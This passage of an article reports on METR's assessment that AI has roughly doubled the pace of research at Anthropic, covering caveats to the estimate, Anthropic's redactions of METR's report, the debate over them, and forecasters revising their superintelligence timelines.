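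METR accepts that the focus on easily checked tasks could make its estimate too high. It adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also inflate the estimate. If the normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be an acceleration of 1.45 times. But the index has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, models' benchmark scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has recently helped to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

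### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...", a phrase METR printed at the top of the public version. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the removed material.

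According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially damaging and would have shown others how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the matter.

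This is a reasonable argument against publishing a list of successful training methods, but it is less persuasive as a reason to keep the evidence from everyone but METR, since a second evaluator or a government body could examine it without publishing it. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting a report at all. He urged Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

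METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Much of the evidence the public cannot see had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed, though most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. An outsider with the same documents might reasonably have reached a different estimate.

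The redactions probably did not make the acceleration look larger than it was. According to 80,000 Hours, the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously, so readers saw a weaker case than METR did. But Anthropic chose what to remove and was about to sell shares to the public, so METR's willingness to object was the only safeguard against misleading redactions.

### Who changed their minds

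Greenblatt changed his estimate the most publicly. He had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had put the uplift for Anthropic's staff at about 1.55 times, a low-confidence guess. It estimated that even a fourfold uplift, which it called very unlikely, would make progress only 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, METR's doubling implies an uplift of more than fourfold. After the report, Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and now thought superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

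These are changes of opinion among people who already took the danger seriously, and they add no measurements. They carry some weight because Greenblatt had been among the more sceptical readers of Anthropic's claims, including its claim about who wrote its code. thezvi was surprised that so many people were surprised. The Opus 5.5 system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, so the step to 1.9 was not large. METR added an outsider's agreement with the company's figure and a judgement that AI was now the main cause.

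The amended prospectus of 10 November gave no figure for the acceleration, so it does not replace McCandlish's promised analysis of the pace.

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google, the published evidence on how AI affects research comes from the companies themselves and is mostly about how staff use the models. An assessment of OpenAI with the same access would be especially useful because it could show whether OpenAI's slope, which changed in 2024, has changed again since.
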